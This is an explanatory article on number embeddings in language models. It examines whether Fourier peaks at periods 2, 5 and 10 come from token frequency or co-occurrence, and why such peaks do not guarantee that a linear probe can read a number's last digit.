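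Some models use one table for both input and output, which is called weight tying. The number embedding e(n) is then the same vector as u(n), so it directly contains the frequency information. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, after 20 billion tokens of training. The tied table closely resembled the untied model's output table. The untied model's input table had hardly changed from its starting values, and its vectors had nearly uniform lengths.

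With separate input and output tables, frequency can still affect the input table in another way. Training adjusts a token's row in that table only when the token occurs in the text the model is reading, so rare tokens stay closer to their random starting vectors. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* found that only the 100 most common words lost all correlation with their starting vectors by the end of training. The arrangement of the embeddings also matched the words' frequency ranks more closely as training went on.

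Much of the research on this subject measures the length, or norm, of token vectors. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. In the tied table of OLMo-1B, however, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and fell only beyond that. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examined tokens for 13 byte values that can't occur in validly encoded text. These tokens had far shorter vectors than ordinary ones in all four models it studied. It also describes the most frequent tokens as drawn towards the average direction of the embeddings and losing length as a result.

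This makes vector length an uncertain guide to how common a number is. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) took short vectors in a financial text-embedding model as a sign that a number was frequent in the training data. By that measure, very small numbers and numbers such as 1800 and 2000 were common, and those in between were rarer. The result is plausible, but if length rises and then falls with frequency, a short vector can belong to either a very common token or a rather rare one.

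Vector length alone can't produce a Fourier peak. If round numbers had longer vectors but every vector pointed in its own random direction, the vectors for 10, 20, 30 and so on would mostly cancel in their class average, and the expected power would be the same at every period. A peak requires many numbers to have a component along a common direction, and this component has to vary with the last digit. The logarithm of frequency in the output table meets this requirement, and so does a drift of frequent tokens towards a common average.

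### Peaks in the bare counts

Fu and colleagues tested how much frequency alone can explain. They trained four types of network from random starting values: a transformer, the attention-based design of most language models; Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two newer designs that update a running summary as they process text; and an LSTM, an older design that also keeps a running summary. The first three have about 320 million parameters each, and the LSTM has 232 million. In every network, 131 million of these parameters are in the embedding table, which is used for both input and output.

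The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each network trained once on a sample of about 10 billion tokens, split into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training took roughly 18,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each. All four networks used the Llama-3 tokenizer, which has 1,000 number tokens.

Fu and colleagues calculated each integer's share of the number tokens in the corpus. They applied the same transform to these 1,000 values as to the embeddings. The spectrum has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, even though they used no model to produce the values. But the counts include fragments of longer numbers, so they reflect the tokenizer as well as writers' preferences.

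It is a little surprising that the peaks are so visible in raw counts, because a few very common numbers dominate them. In the British corpus, 1, 2 and 3 make up about 35% of all whole numbers. A single large value has the same power at every Fourier frequency, which raises the background and makes peaks harder to see. A logarithm compresses these extremes, so embeddings that follow the logarithm of the counts could show the last-digit pattern more clearly than the raw counts do.

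A linear probe, however, can't recover the last digit from the counts, and its accuracy is at chance for every divisor that Fu and colleagues tried. Each number has only one count, which depends on its size as well as its roundness. Numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 7 are also about equally common, so the counts don't distinguish them.

### A corpus with scrambled numbers

The raw counts show that token frequency has the right periods, but not that training transfers them to the embeddings. To test this, Fu and colleagues replaced every number token in the training corpus with a random draw from the overall distribution of number tokens, a condition they call Unigram Replace. Each draw was independent of the surrounding words and of all other draws. The 50 in a sentence about the number of American states might become 7 or 312, and a correct sum would almost always become false.

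The procedure leaves each number about as common as before, so 100 still occurs far more often than 103. The words and the places where a number appears also stay the same, but the text no longer contains any information about which number belongs where. Fu and colleagues then trained the transformer on this corpus in the same way as on the original.

The embeddings from scrambled numbers had almost the same spectrum as those of the ordinary model, with peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. But the probes' κ fell to chance with scrambled numbers, while for the ordinary model it was 96.1% for even against odd, 63.5% for the remainder after division by 5 and 85.4% for the last digit.

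The update rule explains why this should happen. When the numbers are random draws, the best the model can do is learn where a number is likely to come next and give each number a probability proportional to its overall frequency. This requires only the logarithm of each number's frequency, stored along a single direction. Distinguishing 103 from 107 doesn't improve the model's predictions if both are equally common, and a number's identity doesn't help predict the words that follow it. The embeddings then consist of a frequency component plus what remains of the random starting values, which is enough to produce a peak but not for a probe to succeed.

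This is strong evidence that frequency alone can produce the peaks. They remained after the removal of every relation between particular numbers and their contexts, including all the arithmetic in the corpus. So peaks in a model's embeddings may reflect only how common each number is.

### Whether frequency is the only source

Fu and colleagues say that the peaks require only token frequencies. Token frequencies are sufficient to produce the peaks, but the peaks in ordinary models may also have other sources, because Unigram Replace removed other features of the ordinary corpus that could produce them.

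The ordinary transformer's peaks probably have more than one source. Its κ of 85.4% means that the probe correctly classifies the last digit of about 87% of the numbers outside its training set. This requires distinguishing 3 from 7, which in practice means that the average embeddings of the two classes must differ. Harmonic power is N times the spread of the class averages, so any difference between them adds to Φ₁₀. Since numbers ending in 3 and 7 are about equally common, most of this difference must come from something other than frequency.

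The size of this contribution is unknown. A probe can read a weak pattern if there is little other variation in the same directions, so the part that makes digits readable could account for only a small share of the peak. The near-identical spectra suggest that the contribution is small, but this evidence is limited because dividing each spectrum by its median removes differences in overall scale. We also cannot tell from the sum over all entries whether the power lies along one frequency direction or across several digit directions.

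Testing whether frequency is necessary would require the reverse experiment, in which all number tokens are equally common but keep their usual contexts. Fu and colleagues did not test this condition. Their other conditions restrict how much context the model can use or exchange numbers between documents, and they leave the overall frequencies at least roughly intact, so it is no surprise that the peaks survived in all of them. Frequency can't be the only possible source of the peaks in general, since transformers that Fu and colleagues trained only on long additions also developed peaks at the harmonics of ten.

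It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond tied embeddings. All four networks use a single table for input and output, so frequency affects e(n) more directly than in the many large models that have separate tables. Scrambled numbers might still produce peaks in a separate input table, because common tokens would move further from their random starting values than rare ones, but the peaks could be weaker or take longer to develop.

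## Why a peak does not show that the last digit can be read

The network trained on scrambled numbers had the usual peaks, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from its embeddings. Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen for any period, however large the harmonic power. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

1. If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify n mod T above chance.
2. For any T ≥ 2, any power C and any margin ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

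The first part makes harmonic power necessary for a successful probe, and the second makes it insufficient.

### A construction with unreadable digits

The proof of the second part gives each number a single value instead of a vector:

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For T = 10, n mod T is the last digit r, and ⌊n/10⌋ is the number m left after deleting the last digit. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the number 347 has the value 5·7 + 0.03·34 = 36.02.

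In the numbers 0 to 999, every last digit occurs once with each m from 0 to 99, so the B term adds the same amount to all ten class averages. The differences between the averages depend only on A. Harmonic power is N times the variance of the class averages, so Φ₁₀ = 1,000 × 25 × 8.25 = 206,250 for every value of B.

With B = 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 37.97, and those ending in 8 start at 40. Each last digit has its own separate band, so a linear classifier can identify the last digit of every number correctly.

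With B = 31, e(n) runs from 35 to 3,104 for numbers ending in 7, and covers nearly the same range for every other last digit. A linear classifier scores each digit with a straight line in e(n). Two straight lines cross at most once, so the classifier can cut the range into at most ten intervals, each assigned one digit. Within any interval the ten digits come up in turn, so the assigned digit is right about a tenth of the time. Each of the nine cuts can add at most one correct answer, which limits accuracy to 109 out of 1,000, or 10.9%.

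The published proof requires B > 45, so that each group of ten numbers ends before the next begins. At B = 31, which Fu and colleagues use in their illustration, neighbouring groups overlap. For example, 9 has the value 45 and 10 has the value 31. This changes the order in which the digits occur, but a recount gives the same limit of 10.9%.

Both terms must lie on the same axis for this to work. On their project page, Fu and colleagues describe A and B as vectors on independent axes, but a linear probe could then measure each embedding along a direction that B doesn't affect and read the last digit perfectly, however large B was.

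### Harmonic power and visible peaks

The construction keeps the harmonic power fixed, but it doesn't keep the peak equally visible. The same formula can be rearranged as a straight line plus a last-digit pattern:

e(n) = (B/10)·n + (A − B/10)·r

At B = 50 the second term vanishes and e(n) = 5n. This straight line has the same Φ₁₀ of 206,250 but no peak, like any steady trend. In general, each harmonic is about (10A/B)² times as strong as its neighbours. The ratio is about 2.8 million at B = 0.03 and only 2.6 at B = 31. The peak at B = 31 has the same absolute height as at B = 0.03, but the background around it is much higher.

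Random error gives a better example of a prominent peak without a readable last digit. Suppose e(n) is the last digit plus a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is three times that of the class averages. The error is spread evenly over all 1,000 frequencies, while the digit pattern is concentrated in nine. The peak at period 10 would be about 35 times as high as the background, but the best linear classifier would identify the last digit correctly only about 14% of the time.

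The Fourier transform still shows a peak because it averages over the 100 numbers that share a last digit, which reduces the error by a factor of ten. A probe has to classify each number individually, with the full error.

Unreadable here means that a linear classifier cannot recover the last digit. In the construction with B = 31, no two numbers have the same value, so a lookup table could still recover every last digit.

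### The Fisher discriminant

To predict whether a probe will succeed, we need to compare the distance between the classes with the scatter inside them, direction by direction. For a direction v in the embedding space, the Fisher discriminant, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, is the ratio

J(v) = (vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v).

The numerator is the variance of the class averages along v, and the denominator is the variance of the embeddings around their own class average along v. The ratio's largest value over all directions is λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B), where λ_max denotes the largest eigenvalue. The construction has only one direction, and its ratio is 206.25/0.75 = 275 for B = 0.03 and 206.25/800,753, or about 0.0003, for B = 31.

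With more than one direction, how easily the classes can be separated depends on the direction in which their averages differ. Suppose the variance within classes is 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and the class averages have a variance of 1. If the averages differ along the first axis, J is at most 0.01 and the classes overlap almost completely. If they differ along the second, J reaches 100 and the classes are easy to separate. The summed spectrum can be the same in both cases.

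Fu and colleagues turn this into a pair of bounds. If λ_min(S_W) and λ_max(S_W) are the smallest and largest variances within classes along any direction, then

Φ_T / (N·(T−1)·λ_max(S_W)) ≤ λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B) ≤ Φ_T / (N·λ_min(S_W)).

The upper bound divides the whole signal by the smallest scatter. The lower bound allows for a signal spread over T − 1 directions where the scatter is largest. The two bounds differ by a factor of (T−1)·cond(S_W), where cond(S_W), the condition number, is the largest variance divided by the smallest. For the last digit, T = 10, so a condition number of 1,000 makes the bounds differ by a factor of 9,000, and harmonic power is then a very weak indicator of separability.

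The discriminant measures only the best single direction, but separating ten classes may require up to nine. If embeddings separated only even numbers from odd ones, λ_max would be large for T = 10, but a probe could identify the last digit only a fifth of the time. The formula also requires an invertible S_W. With 1,000 numbers in ten classes, S_W can have at most 990 independent directions, so it cannot be inverted for the trained networks, whose embeddings have 1,024 entries. Fu and colleagues note that one can first project the embeddings onto fewer dimensions. The smallest variance, and therefore the condition number, depends on that projection, so the exact values deserve less weight than the large differences between networks.

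### Whether zero power rules out a probe

The first part of Theorem 1 is too strong as stated. Fu and colleagues argue that when Φ_T = 0 all class averages coincide, so no linear probe can distinguish the classes. But a linear classifier can sometimes beat chance even when the averages are equal. Take six numbers with these values:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e(n) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

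The even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, which average zero. The odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2, which also average zero, so Φ₂ = 0. But the rule "negative means even" is correct for 0, 1, 2 and 3 and wrong only for 4 and 5, which gives an accuracy of 67% and a κ of 33%. This counterexample is not in the paper. Repeating the six values along the number line gives the same result for any multiple of six numbers, so the result doesn't depend on the small sample.

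The theorem does hold for logistic regression, the kind of probe that Fu and colleagues use. This probe is trained to minimize a penalty called cross-entropy, not to maximize accuracy, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones. In the example, the two misclassified numbers are twice as far from zero as the four correct ones. With a very small weight, the added penalty on those two cancels the reduction on the other four, and with a larger weight it exceeds the reduction. The best logistic regression therefore has a weight of zero and only guesses.

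*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing a concept from a model's vectors, proves that if all class averages are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Replacing every vector with its class average therefore cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the averages are equal, this makes all the vectors identical, so the predictor makes a constant guess. Cross-entropy is convex, but the share of wrong answers is not, so the proof does not rule out the six-number example.

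*LEACE* also proves the converse: if the averages differ at all, some linear predictor has lower cross-entropy than the constant guess. So Φ_T is zero exactly when a logistic regression fitted to all the numbers can't achieve lower cross-entropy than the constant guess. When Φ_T is positive, the regression can do better, but the improvement may be too small to affect accuracy.

Even a logistic probe can read the last digit when the spectrum has no visible peak. Suppose an embedding has two entries, the last digit r and the number itself multiplied by 100. The probe can read the last digit perfectly from the first entry. But the second entry dominates the summed spectrum, so the last-digit pattern raises each harmonic only 0.01% above the surrounding curve, which is too little to notice.

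### Networks trained on the same text

Fu and colleagues also found that trained networks can have peaks without the last digit being readable. This table shows the probes' κ for the networks they trained on the FineWeb-Edu sample, using the better-performing versions of the transformer and Gated DeltaNet.

| Network | Even or odd | Last digit | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% | yes |
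| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% | yes |
| LSTM | near chance | near chance | yes |
| Token counts, no network | near chance | near chance | yes |

The LSTM has a larger Φ₁₀ than the transformer, but its largest Fisher discriminant is about a hundredth as large.

The LSTM is a fairer and more persuasive comparison than the token counts because its embeddings have as many entries as the transformer's. The token counts give each number only one value, which partly explains why they fail to separate ten classes.

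The spectrum of the LSTM's embeddings closely resembles that of the token counts, and Fu and colleagues suggest that these embeddings capture little about numbers beyond their frequency. This would also explain the small discriminant. Round numbers are more common, so the class averages differ along the direction that stores frequency. But frequency also falls steeply with size, so numbers with the same last digit, such as 7 and 997, would lie far apart in that direction. The class averages would then differ along one of the directions in which numbers within a class vary most.

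Depth doesn't seem to be the cause. A version of the LSTM with four layers instead of 12 had the same large Φ₁₀ and a very large condition number, and the probe failed on it too. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output as in a transformer, made more difference. When Fu and colleagues added them to the 12-layer LSTM, the condition number fell from 8,569 to 1,048, and the probe's κ rose from chance to 85% for even against odd and to 39% for the last digit. The last-digit result is still well below the transformer's, but it shows that the LSTM's training text contained enough information to distinguish the digits.

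It is harder to say why the original LSTM failed. It had no residual connections or normalization layers, and outside the embedding table it had only about half as many parameters as the transformer. It may have been a worse language model that had learned less about every kind of word. The residual version makes the smaller parameter count an unlikely explanation for the complete failure, because residual connections of this kind add few or no parameters.

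In the transformer, harmonic power and probe accuracy both rose smoothly during training for periods 2, 5 and 10. A researcher who studied only transformers could easily conclude that harmonic power measures probe accuracy.

### A puzzle about division by five

The transformer probe correctly predicted the last digit of about 87% of the numbers. The last digit determines the remainder after division by 5, so merging the ten predicted digits into five pairs would give at least 87% accuracy, or a κ of about 84%. Oddly, the probe trained directly on the five remainders had a κ of only 63.5%.

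The explanation is probably geometric. A five-class linear probe must put 3 and 8 in the same class with a single set of weights, which is difficult if their embeddings lie on opposite sides of the others. On a circle of ten digits, 3 and 8 are exactly opposite, and every such pair has its midpoint at the centre. A strong circular component would therefore help a probe identify the last digit but add only scatter to the five-class problem. Whatever the cause, a low κ can mean that the information is present in a form the probe can't easily use for that classification.

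### The effect of the optimizer

An optimizer uses the gradient at each training step to update the network's parameters. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter separately, with Muon, a newer one that treats each weight matrix as a whole. The spectra were nearly identical under both, but the probes' κ for the last digit differed.

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
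|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |

The LSTM used AdamW, so the fairest transformer result to compare it with is 72.1%, which is still far above chance.

In the Muon runs, AdamW updated the embeddings, with the same learning rate as in the AdamW runs, and Muon updated only the weight matrices in the layers. The difference in readability must therefore come mostly from how the layers developed, which changes the gradients that reach the embeddings. The advantage for Mamba-2 under AdamW is small enough that another training run might reverse it, but the transformer's 13-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. Two networks with the same design, training text and spectrum can therefore differ noticeably in how readable their digits are.

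### Single-token numbers in pretrained models

The networks above are small and saw relatively little text. Fu and colleagues also ran linear probes on the number embeddings of eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The table gives κ, in percent, for the remainder after division by each number.

| Model | Parameters | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
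|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | −3.5 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 34.3 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | −10.4 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 73.7 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 48.5 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
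| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 99.8 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

For 2, 5 and 10, the probes are close to perfect on every model. The last digit can therefore be read from these models' embeddings, even though a peak alone would not show this. With frequency alone, the probes performed at chance, so the embeddings must contain much more information about numbers than how common they are.

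The results for 4 need a different baseline. The last digit determines whether a number is even, which leaves two possible remainders out of four. A probe that used only this information would be right half the time and have a κ of 33%. The probe on the small transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu had a κ of 34.9%, so it may have used little more than whether the number was even. GPT-2's 64.5% also requires some information about the tens digit, and the newer models have considerably more.

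### Remainders that the last digit doesn't reveal

The numbers 3, 7 and 9 share no factor with 10, so a number's last digit gives no information about its remainder when divided by any of them. A number with hundreds digit h, tens digit t and last digit u has the same remainder as 2h + 3t + u when divided by 7. For 347, this sum is 25, so the remainder is 4.

An embedding that only stored the three digits separately would not help a linear probe find a number's remainder after division by 7. Among the numbers with any given remainder, each digit occurs about equally often in each place, so the average embeddings for the seven remainders would be almost equal. For the probe to succeed, the embedding has to contain something that depends on the digits in combination, such as a wave of period 7.

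Most of the models seem to lack this for 7. Their κ is also too far below zero to come from guessing. GPT-2 XL's −12.8% corresponds to an accuracy of 3%, whereas guessing would give 14%. One likely reason is that the probe relies on similar numbers in its training set. Two numbers that differ in only one digit leave the same remainder after division by 7 only if those digits differ by 7. If numbers that share digits have similar embeddings, the training numbers closest to a held-out number will usually have a different remainder, which would mislead the probe.

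DeepSeek-V3's κ of 84.4% means that the probe found the right remainder for about 87% of the held-out numbers. Model size may help, but it can't fully explain such results, because for division by 3, Mamba-2.8B has a κ of 99.4%, twice that of the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B. The models also differ in training data and embedding length, and only one of the eight does well on division by 7.

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes can almost always recover the exact integer from its embedding. The most relevant results come from probes that assume a wave-like structure. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) finds equivalent wave structures across models. A set of waves with many different periods could let a linear probe read the remainder after division by 7. But recovering the exact integer doesn't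 guarantee that a linear probe can read the remainder, because the remainder may still be a complicated function of the embedding.

The result for 7 is hard to explain by the popularity of round numbers and the repetition of last digits alone, because neither has a period of seven. The pattern could still come from other features of text, such as multiplication tables, factorizations, worked arithmetic and dates a week apart. The model might also have developed it because it was useful for calculation. The probe can't distinguish these possibilities, and its success with 7 doesn't show where the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in the same model came from.

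## Co-occurrence: numbers that appear in similar contexts

Token frequency can't separate numbers ending in 3 from equally common numbers ending in 7. The most likely explanation for the separation is that they appear with different words or other numbers.

Token frequency has one value for each number, while co-occurrence is a table with one value for each pair of tokens. Two equally common numbers can have very different rows in that table. For example, 24 probably appears near "hours" far more often than 26 does.

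Numbers can have similar rows without ever appearing together. *Numbers in Context*, a study of number use in American English, illustrates the idea with the words "doctor" and "physician", which tend to occur in the same kinds of text even when they don't occur in the same texts. Similarly, 40 and 70 could have similar rows because both often precede "percent".

### Writing habits that sort numbers by last digit

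Several habits in how people write and count could give numbers with the same last digit similar contexts. Prices often end in 49, 79 or 99, so these numbers often follow a currency sign and a decimal point. The minutes in clock times are often 15, 30 or 45, and rounded percentages are often multiples of five. Counting in tens puts 10, 20, 30 and 40 in one list, and counting in fives puts numbers ending in 0 and 5 together.

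Ordinal suffixes link a number's last digit to the text that follows it particularly directly. In English, the last digit determines the suffix (21st, 22nd, 23rd, 24th), except in numbers ending in 11, 12 or 13. If the suffix is a separate token, a model has to distinguish a final 1, 2 or 3 from the other digits to predict it correctly, for 341 as well as for 21, but it doesn't have to calculate anything.

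These habits mix several uses of numbers. *Numbers in Context* distinguishes cardinals, which give quantities, from ordinals, which give positions, and nominals, which serve as labels. Rinaldi and Marelli found from text alone that writers use larger numbers less precisely than smaller ones, but the paper warns that this result may depend on the mixture of uses. Last-digit patterns also come from different uses. Prices often end in 9, ordinals ending in 1, 2 and 3 usually have distinct suffixes, and rounded numbers usually end in 0 or 5, so a number's embedding would combine all of these patterns.

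### From co-occurrence to waves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada and colleagues, shows how a table of word co-occurrences can produce wave-like patterns in word vectors. Its theory covers word embedding models such as word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector for each word from the words near it.

Let P_i be the probability of word i, and let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text. If the two words were independent, P_ij would equal P_i·P_j. The theory uses a matrix M that measures the departure from independence:

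M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (½·(P_ij + P_i·P_j))

If two words occur together three times as often as chance predicts, M_ij = (3 − 1)/2 = 1. This is close to log 3 ≈ 1.10, and in general M_ij approximates log(P_ij / (P_i·P_j)), the pointwise mutual information of the two words. The comparison with chance removes the direct effect of token frequency. If a word becomes twice as common but still appears in the same contexts in the same proportions, P_ij and P_i·P_j both double, and M_ij stays the same.

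To a good approximation, word2vec learns the vectors whose dot products best match M. These vectors can be computed from the eigenvectors of M, the lists of values that M only rescales when it multiplies them, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. The embeddings' coordinates along each principal axis are the entries of one eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the absolute value of its eigenvalue.

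For most sets of words, one has to find the eigenvectors by computer. But if the words lie at equal steps around a cycle, and M depends only on the distance d between two of them, the eigenvectors are always waves. Write M as C(d), where the function C is the co-occurrence kernel. For the ten last digits, take the wave v(s) = exp(2πiks/10) and multiply it by row r of the matrix:

Σ_s C(s − r)·v(s) = [Σ_d C(d)·exp(2πikd/10)]·v(r)

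The wave comes out unchanged except for the factor in brackets. Since C is the same in both directions around the cycle, the sines cancel and the factor is

λ_k = Σ_d C(d)·cos(2πkd/10),

with d running once around the cycle. The embedding of digit r therefore has the coordinates √(2λ_k/10)·cos(2πkr/10) and √(2λ_k/10)·sin(2πkr/10) for k from 1 to 4, and √(λ_5/10)·cos(πr) for k = 5. This assumes that no eigenvalue is negative and that the embeddings have enough dimensions for every wave. The power at frequency k/10 is then proportional to λ_k, so the spectrum of the embeddings is simply the Fourier transform of the kernel.

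### Four kernels for the last digit

Suppose first that only numbers with the same last digit co-occur more than chance predicts, so that C is 1 at distance zero and 0 elsewhere. Then λ_k = 1 for every k, so all five peaks have the same height. This kernel therefore produces the code with ten unrelated clusters.

Now give neighbouring digits half the weight, with C = 0.5 at a distance of one in either direction. The eigenvalues become

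λ_k = 1 + cos(2πk/10).

The largest peak, 1.81, is at period 10, so the two strongest axes of the embeddings show the digits in order around a circle. But the circle accounts for only 45% of the harmonic power, and the peak at period 5 is 72% as high as the one at period 10.

A third kernel links each digit to the one five steps away, as counting in fives would link 0 and 5. With C = 1 at distance zero and 0.5 at distance five,

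λ_k = 1 + 0.5·(−1)^k.

This is 1.5 for the even harmonics, at periods 5 and 2.5, and 0.5 for the rest. The same two periods dominate the frequency profile of round numbers, but there it is because numbers ending in 0 or 5 are common. This kernel treats all digits alike and links 3 with 8 as strongly as 0 with 5.

A broader kernel brings the embeddings closer to a circle. If C falls in equal steps from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance five, period 10 has 84% of the harmonic power. The table gives the height of each peak, with the tallest in each column set to 1.

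| Period | Same digit only | Neighbours at 0.5 | Distance five at 0.5 | Steady decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.33 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

None of these columns matches the outliers in GPT-2-XL, which are missing only period 3.33. But for any set of peak heights, some kernel produces exactly those heights, so a spectrum alone can't refute the co-occurrence explanation. Testing it requires measuring the kernel in text and checking whether it predicts the spectrum.

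### The months of the year

Karkada and colleagues ran this test for the months by counting co-occurrences in 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, giving more weight to words that were closer together. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, and falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. This pattern correctly predicts that the months form a circle in the word embeddings. A similar circle appears in the hidden states of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B.

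Two other groups found the same structure in different corpora. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded only which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of a Wikipedia collection. Before any network processes these records, the twelve months already form a circle along the two directions in which the records vary most. The circle also appears in the weights of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. "Christmas" lies near "December" in these weights, so the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas".

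Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, used a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. They averaged the co-occurrence of all pairs of months the same number of months apart, and these averages explained 87% of the variance among the individual pairs. The predicted positions matched the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names.

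The circle remains even when co-occurrences between months are removed from the statistics. Karkada and colleagues describe this test in their abstract as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they edited the matrix instead of the text. They set every month–month entry of M to zero, as if the months were independent of one another, and then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their embeddings came close to the deleted co-occurrences. The researchers left "May" out when computing the circle's axes because it is also a verb.

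The months get their positions from other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. When thousands of words vary with the season, the seasonal waves have large eigenvalues, and changing 144 entries out of 625 million barely affects them. The circle also depends on the limited number of dimensions. With enough dimensions to reproduce M exactly, the embeddings would reproduce the zeros too, and the circle would disappear.

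In a smaller version of the test, the matrix contained only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without any month–month co-occurrence. The months still formed a circle. When Karkada and colleagues replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months had no clear order, since number words don't vary with the season.

The equivalent for numbers would be last-digit classes that form without any two numbers appearing near each other, because the numbers in each class appear with the same currency signs, suffixes and units. Language models easily meet the condition on dimensions. For example, the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained represents about 128,000 tokens in 1,024 dimensions.

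### Whether the theory applies to last digits

Karkada and colleagues treat number lines as open, like historical years. The number 999 isn't next to 0 the way December is next to January. For an open line with a smooth kernel, their theory gives waves that weaken steadily as frequency increases, with no peak at period 10. Applying the cyclic theory to last digits is therefore an inference, and it also requires assuming that numbers a multiple of ten apart have more similar contexts than other numbers at about the same distance.

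A link too weak to notice in any single pair of numbers could still produce a clear peak. Suppose that M for two numbers below 1,000 falls off as exp(−d/100), where d is the difference between them, and that it is 0.01 higher whenever d is a multiple of ten. Numbers with the same last digit then co-occur about 1% more often than they otherwise would. But each number shares its last digit with 99 others, so the small excesses add up. At period 10, the smooth part of M contributes a power of about 0.06 and the excess contributes 1, which makes the peak about 18 times as high as its surroundings. A real table would also contain sampling error and many other patterns, which this example leaves out.

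The symmetry assumption is also doubtful for digits, because it implies that no position on the cycle is special, and round numbers clearly are. For historical years, Karkada and colleagues found that the many articles about the two world wars weakly break the symmetry and put kinks in the curve. The preference for 0 and 5 probably breaks it more strongly for digits. Some links also don't depend on distance. When a text gives two percentages that add up to 100, such as 63 and 37, their last digits sum to ten. This links 3 with 7 and 1 with 9, although the first pair is four steps apart on the cycle and the second only two.

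Without the symmetry, co-occurrence can still produce peaks at the harmonics of ten, because any difference between the class averages produces them. With the symmetry, we can also predict the peaks' relative heights and the shape that the digits form.

None of these studies tested the prediction on last digits. Karkada and colleagues examined months, calendar dates, years and US states. Storan and colleagues examined months, musical chords and stars, and they caution that many families of words will lack the necessary symmetry. The closest evidence comes from years. Karkada and colleagues fitted the co-occurrence of years with a smooth exponential curve, which does not rise at intervals of ten. They found that years with the same last digit have similar hidden states in Gemma 2 2B, but they attribute this to its tokenizer, which splits years into separate digits.

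### Restricting what a network can learn from

Fu and colleagues tested co-occurrence more directly, though they did not measure a kernel. They trained the same transformer several times, each time removing a different kind of context.

The Swap Numbers condition keeps every word in place but replaces the number tokens in each training sequence with a continuous run of number tokens from elsewhere in the corpus, in their original order. This preserves the relations among numbers but destroys those between numbers and words. For example, a list such as 10, 20, 30 can stay intact but may end up in a paragraph about the French Revolution.

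Isolate-k does nearly the reverse by dividing each sequence into segments with at most k number tokens and preventing attention from crossing the boundaries. The boundaries lie halfway through the text between numbers, so each number keeps some words on both sides. The method also restarts the position markers in every segment and doesn't train the model to predict across a boundary. The text is the same as in ordinary training. With k = 1, the model never processes two number tokens together.

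The third kind of restriction cuts each sequence of 1,024 tokens into short, independent windows. With a window of two tokens, the model predicts each token from at most one preceding token.

Fu and colleagues also applied two older methods, word2vec and PPMI, to the same 10 billion tokens. PPMI uses the pointwise mutual information of word pairs and replaces negative values with zero. The table gives the linear probe's κ for the last digit in each case.

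| Training condition | What it removes | κ, last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | nothing | 85.4% |
| Swap Numbers | links between numbers and words | 28.8% |
| One number per segment | all interaction between numbers | 45.0% |
| Two numbers per segment | most interaction between numbers | 53.0% |
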